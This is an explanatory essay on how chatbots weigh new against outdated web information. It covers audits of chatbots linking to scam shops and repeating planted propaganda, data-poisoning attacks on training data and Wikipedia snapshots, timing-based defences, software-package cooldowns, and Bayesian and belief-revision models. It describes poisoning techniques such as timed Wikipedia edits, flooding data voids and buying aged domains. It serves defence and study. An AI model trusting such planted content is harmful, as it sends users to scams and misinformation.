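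Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiting, measured how often chatbots link to risky sites on the live web. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, including where to buy their products and whether they had regional websites. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports 6,795 answers in total. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

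Those figures include answers that warned the user about the site. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 57% of answers with a risky site recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% advised against it. Since about 9% of all answers contained a risky site, roughly 5% of all answers recommended one. Podqi also counted abandoned domains as risky, because a scammer could take them over later, so some of these sites weren't selling anything. The overall rate fell from 12% in the first round of questions to 7% in the second, although both rounds were in the same month.

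Podqi's figures suggest that competition from honest pages matters, though they don't include the age of the sites. Risky links came up about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. They appeared in 16% of answers about regional shops and international delivery. In some of those cases the chatbot invented a regional shop for a brand that had none, so no honest page could have competed.

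Planted pages can also take the place of a real site that has closed. The British shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, the retailer Next took it over, and its website closed. In June the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT was linking to cloned Russell & Bromley shops, which took payment and delivered nothing. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports Ask Silver's explanation that people were still looking for the closed site. The right answer was that the official site no longer existed, so outdated information made it easier for the clones to get into ChatGPT's answers. But the official site doesn't have to be closed, because Ask Silver also found clones of Dunelm, a home furnishings chain whose site was still open.

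Chatbots sometimes give wrong web addresses without any help from scammers. When the security company Netcraft asked for the login pages of 50 brands in 2025, the answers contained 97 domains, and 33 didn't belong to the brand. Five belonged to unrelated companies and the other 28 were unregistered or inactive, according to Techlicious. None was an active phishing site, but a scammer could register one of the unused domains and wait for chatbots to send visitors there.

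*AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, doesn't separate planted numbers from outdated ones and plain mistakes. The 36% also seems to apply only to customer service numbers. The overall error rate can't be above 32%, because ChatGPT, the least accurate model, gave the right number 68% of the time. Gemini gave the right number 89% of the time.

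The harm is more direct when an AI agent can buy things itself. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test of nine models in which agents bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 runs. The rate varied widely between models, and Claude Opus never bought it.

### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard has asked leading chatbots about false news stories since 2024, and its audits come closest to measuring how web search has changed the balance between staleness and capture. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to 0%. NewsGuard blames web search, because chatbots that had often declined by citing the end of their training data now answered from whatever they found online.

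Refusals did fall and false answers did rise, then, but so did correct ones. NewsGuard sorts every response into one of three groups (false, declined or debunked), so the missing figures are easy to work out:

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Declined | Debunked | Repeated, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
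| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Between August 2024 and August 2025, refusals fell by 31 percentage points, while false answers rose by 17 and debunks by 14. Under Pham and Tran's scoring, in which a wrong answer cancels out a right one, the chatbots would have scored 33 per 100 questions in 2024 and 30 in 2025, which is almost no change. Someone who thinks a false answer does more harm than a correct one does good would still consider this a loss.

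The July figures, from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), make the yearly trend look less reliable. False answers rose by 15 percentage points between July and August 2025, almost as much as in the whole year. The share of debunks was 60% in June, 75% in July and 65% in August. Chatbots had web search throughout those three months, so most of these changes must have had other causes.

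One likely cause is the choice of claims. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) explains that each audit uses only ten claims and tests each with a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. A single claim that fooled every chatbot every time would therefore add ten percentage points to the average. Results for individual chatbots are even less precise, because each is based on only 30 answers. The Decoder gives error rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini in August 2025, which are three and five answers.

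Perplexity's results also don't fit NewsGuard's explanation. Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and a year later repeated almost half of the claims tested, but it had searched the web since its launch in 2022. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024), an earlier NewsGuard audit, had already found chatbots repeating false claims in a third of responses in June 2024. All of those claims came from one network of fake local news sites, which also suggests that the rate depends heavily on which claims NewsGuard picks.

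Later audits haven't shown a steady rise. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) puts the rate of false answers at just over 28% for 11 chatbots, which is higher than in July 2025 but lower than in August.

The audits have a more basic problem as a measure of the trade-off, because every claim in them is false. NewsGuard counts refusals as failures, but it cannot penalise a chatbot for rejecting true news. Gemini 3 would have done very well on a test like this when it was refusing to believe Karpathy that the year was 2025.

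The marketing software company Ahrefs invented a brand named Xarumei, gave it a website and asked AI products 56 questions about it. Claude kept answering that the brand didn't exist, but it had never visited the website. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* reports that the marketing writer Roger Montti therefore argued that the result could be called a failure as easily as a success. A chatbot that behaved this way would also deny the existence of a real company that opened last month.

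A better audit would add ten true stories of the same age and test each chatbot with search on and off. This would show how many more true stories a chatbot accepts with search on for each additional false one.

### Too many false pages or too few true ones?

A data void is a question on which reliable sources have published almost nothing. The idea is older than chatbots. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) cites a 2019 report on it by the research institute Data & Society.

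NewsGuard attributes false answers about the news largely to propagandists who flood the web with pages for chatbots to find. *LLMs grooming or data voids* attributes them instead to gaps in reliable coverage. If flooding is enough by itself, it should also work on subjects that reliable sources cover well, but if gaps are the main cause, a false claim should usually fail once reliable pages cover it.

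The best recent evidence is a test that the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran, all of which had appeared since December 2025. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. That is better than in NewsGuard's audit of August 2025, but the audit also used malicious prompts, which NPR left out, so chatbots may not have improved.

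Two of the claims show how much coverage can matter. After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. A month later, when there was plenty of honest reporting to find, every chatbot rejected that version. The other claim, that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, came from a video that impersonated the French magazine *Le Point*. Meta AI credited the story to the magazine and didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. *Le Point* had never reported the story, so there was no original article to compare with the video.

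Gaps can't be the whole explanation, because products that search the same web performed very differently. NPR found that chatbots challenged false claims more often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above those results challenged them less often. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, but Microsoft Bing's failed to challenge most of them. The companies' different search indexes may explain some of that difference, but how each product evaluates its sources probably matters too.

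A working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR. Flooding and gaps in reliable coverage therefore seem to work together. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

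Some people appear to be trying to fill such gaps in bulk. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days. An advertising firm had built the site with money from the Israeli government, apparently to make chatbots more likely to argue Israel's case. The speed of publication is good evidence of intent, but it isn't evidence that any chatbot's answers changed.

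The experiments with swapped dates show that a newer date can make a model prefer a passage, but they don't measure how much this helped any of the planted pages here. The test of Xarumei, an invented brand, comes closest to a fair one because every page about it was new. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* reports that Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions in the first round, partly by confusing the brand with the phone maker Xiaomi, a mistake nobody had planted. Ahrefs then added an official page of questions and answers, along with three fake sources that contradicted one another. With no old pages to choose from, ChatGPT's models still cited the company's official page in 84% of their answers.

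On the first day of a real news story, every page about it is new and there are only a few, so a page's newness is almost impossible to separate from its lack of competition. A rule against relying on new pages would leave a chatbot with nothing to answer from, but without that rule its answer depends on whoever published first.

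## What do waiting periods and age checks achieve, and what do they cost?

A system can also use a waiting period, which is a fixed delay between when new content appears and when the system accepts it. This works only if somebody checks the content in the meantime.

A waiting period does more harm when people need the information sooner. Home Depot announced its new chief executive six days before the appointment took effect, so a system that waited seven days would have given the wrong name for about one day. The same wait would make a system useless for earthquake warnings.

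### A vote among 24 months

Wang and Feizi apply a kind of waiting to training data. Many defences against data poisoning assume a limit on the number of poisoned items, which is little use if an attacker can always post more. Wang and Feizi limit the timing of the attack instead, using two measures:

earliness = month collection ends − month of the first poisoned item + 1

duration = month of the last poisoned item − month of the first + 1

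If an attacker posts from March to May and collection ends in December, the attack's earliness is ten months and its duration is three months.

Their defence trains a separate model on each month's data and takes a vote among the latest models, for example the latest 24. An attack that began τ months ago can affect only the τ newest models, however many fakes the attacker posts. This limit holds only if attackers can't backdate their items.

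Suppose all 24 models would give the right answer if nobody attacked. In the worst case, the attack makes every model it reaches give the same wrong answer, so the vote is 24 − τ to τ. With 11 poisoned months, the right answer still wins by 13 to 11. With 12, the vote is tied, and the right answer may lose because a fixed order of the answers breaks ties. With 13, the right answer loses by 13 to 11.

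The vote also delays true changes. About 13 monthly models would have to give the new chief executive's name before the system did, so it would go on giving the old name for roughly a year. It could take longer, because some pages still give the old name months after a change. A vote among six models would accept the new name after three or four months, but it could withstand only two or three months of poisoning.

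Wang and Feizi tested the method on a much simpler task than answering questions: sorting HuffPost headlines into 41 categories, such as travel and politics. They used 191,939 headlines from 2012 to 2017 and tested on the last 35 months. With 24 one-month models, they could prove for a sizable share of the test headlines that no attack begun within the previous 8 to 11 months would change the answer. For attacks limited by duration, the figure was 6 to 9 months, because a short attack could hit any part of the two years, including the months where it would do the most damage.

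These figures are below 11 or 12 months because the models often disagreed. For instance, if the four oldest models already give the attacker's answer, the other 20 can withstand only seven or eight months of poisoning.

The headlines also show what it costs to rely on older data. The table gives the accuracy of a single model trained on the latest 1, 6 or 12 months:

| Category | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
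|---|---|---|---|
| World news | 59.0% | 36.8% | 25.6% |
| Politics | 62.1% | 55.4% | 54.0% |
| Travel | 52.3% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| College | 42.3% | 51.7% | 57.3% |
| All categories | 54.1% | 53.5% | 53.2% |

Older headlines improved results for travel and college, where more examples were useful, but made them much worse for world news. Averaging across categories hides both effects. But part of the loss on world news may come from HuffPost reorganising its website, because most categories were used in only some months. A model trained on a year of headlines could have learned to file a story under a section that no longer existed.

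Longer training periods also weaken the protection against short attacks. If each model trains on 12 months of data, a single poisoned month will be in the training data of 12 of the 24 models that vote.

It would be hard to protect a chatbot this way. Wang and Feizi's monthly models all shared one language model, RoBERTa, and each month's data trained only a small classifier on top of it. If someone had planted text in RoBERTa's training data, it would have affected all 24 voting models. Most of a chatbot's knowledge is in the underlying language model, which would be shared. A developer could instead train 24 separate language models, each on one month of text, but a single month's text may not mention a small hotel's telephone number.

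### Giving editors a day

A much shorter wait could protect the Wikipedia snapshots that developers train on. To make it harder for attackers to time their edits, Carlini and colleagues propose copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place all day to be sure of success. They use 2.5 hours as the average time before editors undo a bad edit, which gives a protected share of

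1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90.

The remaining chance of about 1 in 10 is higher than the 1 in 15 estimated for the existing snapshots, but that estimate was deliberately low. An attacker who knew the exact snapshot time could currently make the edit a minute beforehand and nearly always succeed, and randomising would remove that advantage. Randomising does not stop bad edits that last more than a day, and it works less well if an attacker keeps restoring the false text from new accounts.

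They also propose copying each article, holding the copy for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. By their figures, a one-day hold would let through a fifth as many bad edits as a five-minute one. The corrections have to come from trusted editors because an attacker could otherwise use the day to delete true statements. A one-day delay hardly matters for training data, since months may pass before anyone uses the model.

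Waiting periods and age checks protect busy articles better than quiet ones. Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to choose articles with few readers, or articles in languages with few moderators, because false edits last longer there.

If a system holds a copy for a day before using it, an edit's survival becomes evidence that the edit is good. Suppose 5 in every 100 new edits are bad (an invented figure), and that editors undo 90% of the bad ones within a day and leave the good ones alone. On average, 95 good edits and half a bad one remain, so the share of bad edits falls from 5% to about 0.5%. The real improvement would be smaller, because the 90% is based only on edits that somebody eventually undid and leaves out bad edits that nobody caught.

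Wikipedia records the time of every edit, which means a system could date each sentence separately and hold back only the newest ones.

### Blocking new domains

Age checks on websites are cruder. A company can block or flag recently registered domains if it can find out how old they are. *Experimental New Domain / Domain Age API* (Ullrich, 2022) describes a free service that gives the date the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security group, first saw a domain. The dates come from registration records, public logs of the certificates that websites use for encryption, and the centre's own server logs.

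Ullrich entered 31 January 2011 for a list of old and popular domains, reasoning that the exact date probably doesn't matter once a domain is old enough. Google's hostAge attribute has a similar cut-off.

A check like this would work well against scammers who register web addresses that chatbots have invented, because those domains would be hours or days old when the scam began. It would also block every honest business that opened this week, and it would miss a scam file on a university's hacked website. Ullrich offers the date as one detail for an investigator to consider, which seems a better use than automatic blocking.

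### Waiting periods for software

The best evidence about waiting comes from software. Most programs rely on packages, which are reusable code that other people publish on registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. An attacker who steals a publisher's password can upload a malicious version of a popular package, and automatic tools may install it within minutes. The registry records when each version was uploaded, so an attacker can't backdate a malicious one. The registry can also withdraw a bad version once someone reports it.

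GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack in which someone tricked one publisher into giving up their login details. The attacker then released malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than two billion weekly downloads. The malicious versions redirected cryptocurrency payments and were available for about two hours, so anyone who waited even a day before updating avoided them.

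Waiting periods are older than this attack. The update tool Renovate introduced one in 2019 because publishers sometimes withdrew new versions within 72 hours, which broke other people's software. Waiting periods became a common security measure only in 2025 and 2026. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) counts five JavaScript package managers that added one within six months, and the main tools for Python and Ruby followed.

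Few projects at first turned on the waiting period in Dependabot, GitHub's update tool. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, looked at 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 (9%) adopted the waiting period in the ten months after it became available. Projects that kept a general delay set it to seven days 64.3% of the time.

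That choice may come more from software defaults than from evidence about attacks. Warnings from automated security checkers prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security. One of these checkers, zizmor, by default flags any delay shorter than seven days.

Several tools now wait unless the user tells them not to. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced a three-day default in July, and version 11 of pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, waits one day. The table adds other delays from Nesbitt's survey:

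| Tool or system | Standard wait |
|---|---|
| Automatic updates of VS Code extensions | 2 hours |
| pnpm 11 | 1 day |
| Dependabot | 3 days |
| Renovate's recommended settings for npm | 3 days |
| Debian, from "unstable" to "testing" | 2–10 days |
| Snyk's automatic upgrades | 21 days |

### How many attacks would a delay have stopped?

According to Nesbitt, the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* lists 21 well-known incidents from 2018 to 2026. By its assessment, a seven-day wait would have stopped 11, reduced the harm from two and had no effect on eight.

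Five of those eight are a poor test of waiting, because four didn't involve packages from a registry and the fifth was an honest mistake in the code. A week's wait would have stopped 11 of the remaining 16.

Much of that benefit comes on the first day. Based on the times in the list, a one-day wait would have stopped at least six attacks and a three-day wait at least eight. Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* says that even 12 hours would have been enough to stop two of the best-known attacks, s1ngularity in 2025 and the attack on the Axios package in March 2026. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* justifies the tool's 24-hour default by saying that people usually detect malware quickly.

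The attack on the security scanner Trivy probably doesn't belong among the 11. As *Dependency cooldowns* explains, the attackers overwrote existing versions instead of releasing a new one. A check on the age of a version could have let the attack through, just as a check on the age of a web address misses a new image at an old address.

Both collections consist of famous attacks on popular software, where thousands of people might notice something odd. For comparison, GitHub published more than 6,500 warnings about malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* acknowledges that it isn't a controlled study.

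*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), an older and less selective study, found much longer delays. The malicious packages it covers were published between 2015 and 2019 and were available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them. The median was 67 days, so most of them would have passed a seven-day wait.

Detection has probably become faster since then, but obscure packages can still go unnoticed. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a new detector that found 219 malicious packages still on PyPI. People had downloaded them 39,420 times in three months, or about 180 times each, whereas Axios gets around 100 million downloads a week.

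These obscure packages are less relevant to update tools, which mostly install new versions of software that a project already uses. They are more relevant to the web, where anyone can publish a page that almost nobody reads. Such a page can pass any waiting period without anyone checking it.

Waiting also reveals few ordinary mistakes. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) reports a median of about 71 months between the first release of a flawed npm package and the publication of the flaw, and a one-week wait covers only about 0.3% of that time.

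Even where waiting works, it may not be the best protection. In *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) reviews the attacks Woodruff cited and argues for limiting what software can do once installed. Malicious code does less harm if a program that can read passwords can't also contact arbitrary websites.

### Attackers can wait too

An attacker who knows the length of the wait can plan around it. The person who planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, first spent about two years winning the maintainer's trust. Malicious code in the event-stream package went unnoticed for two months. GitHub accepts that a delay does little against code designed to lie dormant, and Datadog Security Labs expects patient attackers to postpone the harmful behaviour until the wait ends.

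Waiting periods make attacks slower and riskier, even if they don't prevent them. Malicious code that stays dormant during the wait is still public, so security companies have longer to find it. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, which opposes this kind of waiting, points out that in most of these attacks the package's real owner never authorised the release, so an owner who learned of it during the wait could raise the alarm. This helps much less if the attacker is the owner, or has spent years earning the owner's trust.

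A false telephone number has to be on the page to deceive anyone, so it can't lie dormant as code can. But a scammer could publish a harmless page, let it age and then add the number. A crawler can prevent this by restarting the waiting period whenever the important text changes, though that also delays an honest company's correction to an old page.

Attackers may also switch to channels that have no waiting period. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Attackers Are Targeting AI Coding Tools* (2026) reports that as registries added protections, attackers began trying routes the protections don't cover, such as tasks that run automatically inside programmers' editing software. If an AI system delayed new web pages but accepted new forum comments at once, we should expect more planted comments.

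### Age is for sale

An attacker facing an age check may find it easier to buy something old than to wait. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers routinely buy expired domains, including some that belonged to defunct banks. Attackers also take over abandoned software packages, and the longest-lived malicious package in *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, which went undetected for 1,216 days, was one of these.

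The remedy is to check the age of the new version instead of the age of the package. Most package tools already do this, but the check depends on using the right date. Nesbitt describes a weakness in how Dependabot handles GitHub Actions, which are scripts that automate work on a project. Dependabot uses the date when someone saved the code, so code saved 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day check. The person saving the code can also set that date, so it is a claim rather than a record of when the code was first seen.

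### Urgent fixes

Some new versions repair security flaws that attackers may already be exploiting, and every hour of delay leaves those flaws open for longer. Willison, a programmer who has written about waiting periods since 2025, calls this the one counter-argument to them.

Most tools deal with this by making exceptions. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately and applies its three-day wait only to other updates. Hex, a package manager for the programming language Elixir, lifts the wait if the version in use has a published security warning or its publisher has withdrawn it. This test is sensible because it depends on a problem with the old version. If a tool instead lifted the wait for any release described as a security fix, attackers would describe their malware that way.

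An exception to a waiting period fails if only some of the tools involved apply it. *dependency cooldown considered harmful* describes a project whose security check rejects any software with a known flaw, while its waiting period hides the repaired version. Until the wait ends, the project fails its own check and the scheduled update can't go ahead. Dependabot now avoids one form of this problem by overriding the waiting periods in pnpm and Yarn when it installs a security fix.

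### If everybody waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects to waiting on both moral and practical grounds. People who wait depend on others to install the new version first, get hacked and report it. If everyone waited a week, the argument goes, nobody would find the problem during that week.

We can estimate when this would start to matter. Suppose only people who install a release can discover an attack, and halving their number doubles the time discovery takes. The malicious versions of chalk and debug lasted two hours. If only 1 in 84 of the usual users had installed them immediately, discovery would have taken 168 hours, or a week. With a three-day wait, the limit would be 1 in 36.

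This was unlikely when 9% of projects waited, but it is more likely now that Dependabot waits by default. Tanaka and colleagues cite an estimate that Dependabot accounts for more than 65% of automated updates on GitHub.

For popular packages, however, discovery probably doesn't depend on victims, because security companies scan new releases without waiting for complaints. In the Axios attack, according to *patch fast let it bake*, the company Socket flagged the malicious version within about six minutes. But scanners can't find everything, and a backdoor as well hidden as the one in XZ Utils may be discovered only when someone using the software notices a problem. If everyone waited the same number of days, that discovery would come later.

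*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes that the registry delay new versions for everyone. Each new version would spend a few days in a public queue before people could install it normally. During that time, scanners could examine it, volunteers could try it, and the registry could tell the package's owners that a release was coming. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, has long used such a queue. The registry would have to pay for some reviews, although it could charge companies for faster ones.

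The article's author is building a public memory where AI agents leave instructions for one another, and plans to give it two queues for new notes. Moderators would check each note for attacks, and the agent's owner would check that it revealed no secrets. The web has no central registry that could hold back new pages this way, but a company that runs a search index could use its own software to check new pages before its chatbot used them.

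## How should a model weigh a new claim?

Waiting periods treat every new claim alike, but a page naming a new chief executive deserves more trust than one giving a new support number, even if both appeared this morning. Bayes' rule can put numbers on the difference. Let c be the chance that the fact has changed since the system last had good evidence about it. Let r be the chance of seeing such a page if the fact has changed, and f the chance of seeing it if the fact hasn't, because someone planted it or made a mistake. The belief in the change should then be

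cr / (cr + (1 − c)f).

The values below are invented, but they reflect real differences. Companies replace their chief executives fairly often and announce it widely. They seldom change their support numbers, and when they do, they may only edit a contact page. Scammers also have a strong motive to plant false support numbers.

| | New chief executive | New support number |
|---|---|---|
| c (the fact has changed) | 0.10 | 0.02 |
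| r (such a page appears if it has) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f (such a page appears if it hasn't) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Belief in the change | 91% | 17% |

The gap is easier to explain in odds, which are c/(1 − c) multiplied by r/f. The odds are 1/9 × 90, or 10 to 1, for the chief executive and 1/49 × 10, or about 1 to 5, for the support number. Volatility accounts for a factor of about 5 in that gap and the quality of the evidence for a factor of 9, so a system that estimated only how often facts change would miss the larger factor.

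The formula accounts for the age of the model's own knowledge, through c, but not the age of the page. If support numbers change at 2% a year and the model last had good evidence five years ago, c is about 0.10 and belief in the same page rises to 52%. Karhade resets the age to zero whenever a new observation repeats the old value, which is sensible if the observation is a fresh check but misleading if it is a copy of an old page. For something with no history, such as a new hotel, Karhade uses the rate of change for similar things.

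The model should also include what the search failed to find when it defines "such a page". If the vice president had died of rabies, every newspaper would have reported it. The chance of finding the story only on an unknown local news site would be almost zero, so r was tiny.

The formula gives the belief that the fact has changed, which isn't quite the belief that the new value is right. When Marcia Hannon found that the airline number on the tickets no longer worked, c rose to nearly 1. But scammers can publish a false number whether or not the real one has changed. If they are equally likely to do so either way, and r counts only honest pages, the belief in the new number itself is about

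cr / (cr + f).

For the support number in the table, the two formulas give nearly the same result, 16.9% and 16.7%. When c is 1, the first gives 100% and the second gives 91%, or 50% if scammers target the question so heavily that f is 0.5. A dead telephone line is good evidence that something has changed, but it doesn't support any particular new number.

### Confirmation and copies

A second page that reached the same conclusion independently multiplies the odds by r/f again. For the support number, that raises the belief from 17% to 67%, and a third independent page would raise it to 95%.

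A copy adds nothing, because it would repeat the claim whether or not the claim was true. Usually a system can't be sure whether a page is a copy. If there is a chance s that the second page just copied the first, it multiplies the odds by

(s + (1 − s)r) / (s + (1 − s)f).

| Chance that the second page is a copy | Odds multiplied by | Belief in the new number |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 67% |
| 10% | 3.8 | 44% |
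| 50% | 1.4 | 23% |
| 100% | 1 | 17% |

Even a 10% chance of copying removes most of the second page's value as evidence. Honest sources have this problem too. Several news organisations carried the fake Emulex announcement, but they all got it from one distributor.

It is usually better to find one source that an attacker can't easily write to. Suppose the airline's website has a 0.9 probability of showing the number if the number is real and a 0.001 probability if it's fake, since someone might have hacked the site. Finding the number there multiplies the odds that it's real by 900, which raises the probability from 17% to more than 99%.

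Whether a page stays up is also evidence of whether it is true. If 95% of true pages and 10% of planted ones are still up after a week, finding the page still up multiplies the odds that it is true by 9.5, and belief in the support number rises from 17% to 66%. If the page is gone, belief falls to about 1%. Under these assumptions, about three-quarters of such pages would be gone, so a system that saves the number on the first day and never checks the page again loses most of the benefit of waiting.

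This depends on somebody removing the planted pages. Many malicious software packages have stayed up for at least a week, and if 90% of the planted pages did too, the belief would rise only from 17% to 18%.

### When to act, ask, hedge or wait

A belief of 66% may be enough for one purpose and far too little for another. Let A be the loss from using a false claim and B the loss from ignoring a true one. Using the claim is better on average if the belief is above

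A / (A + B).

Hannon's scammer charged $4,500. If dialling an outdated number wastes $20 worth of time (an invented figure), a system should be 99.6% sure that a new number is right before giving it out. For a casual question about who runs Home Depot, accepting a false new name is about as bad as sticking with an outdated one, so 50% is enough.

This makes the rough guesses less worrying. If f for the support number is anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2, the belief ranges from 51% to 5%, always far below 99.6%. For the chief executive, values of f from 0.002 to 0.05 give beliefs from 98% to 67%, all above 50%. A system needs precise estimates only if the belief is close to the threshold.

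Outdated information is also sometimes easy to detect. A call to an old phone number that no longer works fails to connect, whereas a scammer will answer a planted one. Trying the old number first therefore does little harm, unless someone else has taken it over, as can happen with old web domains. But when a chatbot names the wrong chief executive, there is no failed call to reveal the error.

A system can also check, hedge or wait. Checking is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected loss from the best choice the system could make without it. If the system is 66% confident in the new number, ignoring it costs about $13 on average and using it costs about $1,530, so a reliable check is worth up to about $13. Looking at the airline's own website costs much less.

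Hedging means giving both answers with their dates and sources. It works well for a reader who wants to know who runs a company, but it's much less useful for a telephone number, because a worried traveller may dial whatever number is on the screen. An agent that has to make the call or payment itself can't hedge.

Waiting makes sense only when delay does little harm. If missing a real earthquake warning is a thousand times worse than passing on a false one, a 0.1% chance that a warning is real is enough to justify passing it on immediately, marked as unconfirmed.

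Syed and colleagues tried to automate the decision to check. Their system scores each piece of evidence by its age and its source's reliability, then limits its confidence in an answer to the lowest score. If that score is too low, the system requests fresh data instead of answering. In a test on 897 news questions, it flagged about 29% of all answers but only 25% of the model's confident wrong answers, so flagging at random would have worked slightly better. The researchers point out that every passage in this test was already relevant, which left the system little to distinguish.

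The check did better when the system had to find its own passages and the researchers supplied the date each question was about. Declining the questions with the worst-dated evidence raised the score for finding the right passages from 0.34 to 0.47. Judging by those figures, though, the system declined about two-thirds of the questions. Neither test included planted pages, and a planted page published this morning would pass any check that looks only at age.

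### Does new information have to win?

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied a simpler version of the problem since the 1980s. The standard theory of belief revision is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Hansson's *Logic of Belief Revision* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2006, revised July 2026) describes the theory and its rivals, several of which he helped to develop.

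AGM represents beliefs as a set K of sentences that also contains everything that follows from them. Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes a sentence p. Expansion, K + p, adds p and removes nothing. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and keeps the set consistent by first removing the opposite of p:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

Suppose a model's existing beliefs, K, include "Decker runs Home Depot" and "Home Depot has only one chief executive", and the new claim, p, is "McPhail runs Home Depot". The two old beliefs together imply that p is false, so accepting p means giving up at least one of them. Gärdenfors proposed giving up whichever is less "entrenched", meaning less useful for explaining and deciding things. Here that is the belief that Decker runs Home Depot.

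AGM's Success postulate for revision requires that p is always in K ∗ p, so the revised beliefs always include the new sentence. Applied directly to web pages, it would make a model accept every telephone number a scammer posted. The encyclopedia calls Success the most controversial of the six basic postulates.

A widely discussed postulate for repeated revisions, which Darwiche and Pearl proposed in 1997, goes further. If q contradicts p, then

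(K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q.

Under this rule, an agent that learns q after p ends up with the same beliefs as if it had never heard p. So if an agent sees ten confirmations of an airline's real number and then one false page, it ends up with the same beliefs as if it had seen only the false page. Singh exploited this weakness in memory systems that always trust the newest entry.

AGM's defenders could reply that p is a claim the agent has already decided to accept, so the theory only describes how to fit it in. That seems fair, but it leaves out the decision that matters here. Hansson and others built theories that include it:

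| Theory | What happens to a new claim | Applied to a scammer's number |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-revision | The agent accepts it only if it has more value than the beliefs it contradicts | The agent keeps the old number if that is better supported |
| Screened revision | The agent accepts it unless it contradicts a protected core | If the old number is in the core, no real change can ever replace it |
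| Credibility-limited revision | The agent accepts it only if it belongs to a set of credible claims | The agent rejects it if unknown pages aren't credible about telephone numbers |
| Selective revision | The agent may accept part of it | The agent accepts that the number may have changed, but not the new number |
| Improvement | The claim becomes more plausible, perhaps without being believed | The agent keeps the old number, but later confirmation is more likely to change its mind |

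Selective revision would have suited Hannon best, because the old number really had stopped working. Screened revision can go wrong when it protects a false belief. Gemini 3 behaved as if "the year is 2024" were in its protected core, so it rejected good evidence against it.

These theories offer little guidance on which claims should count as credible, and the probability calculation can fill that gap. But converting probabilities into a set of accepted sentences loses information. If a system accepts ten unrelated claims at 91% each, it also accepts that all ten are true, though the chance of that is only about 39%. Keeping the probabilities in memory avoids this problem.

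The encyclopedia also describes what should happen when a source turns out to be worthless. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and drops both beliefs. If a reliable source later confirms that Cleopatra had a child, the reader should not go back to believing in the son and daughter, although a disputed AGM postulate called Recovery implies that they should. Similarly, if an agent learns that a page was planted and the airline later confirms that it has changed its number, the agent should not restore the number on the planted page.

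The distinction between revision and updating also helps explain why models reject true news. In this literature, "revision" means learning more about an unchanged world, and "updating" means learning that the world has changed. Suppose you know a table has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If you're told there's a book, you should conclude there's no magazine. If you're told instead that someone has since put a book there, you should draw no conclusion about the magazine.

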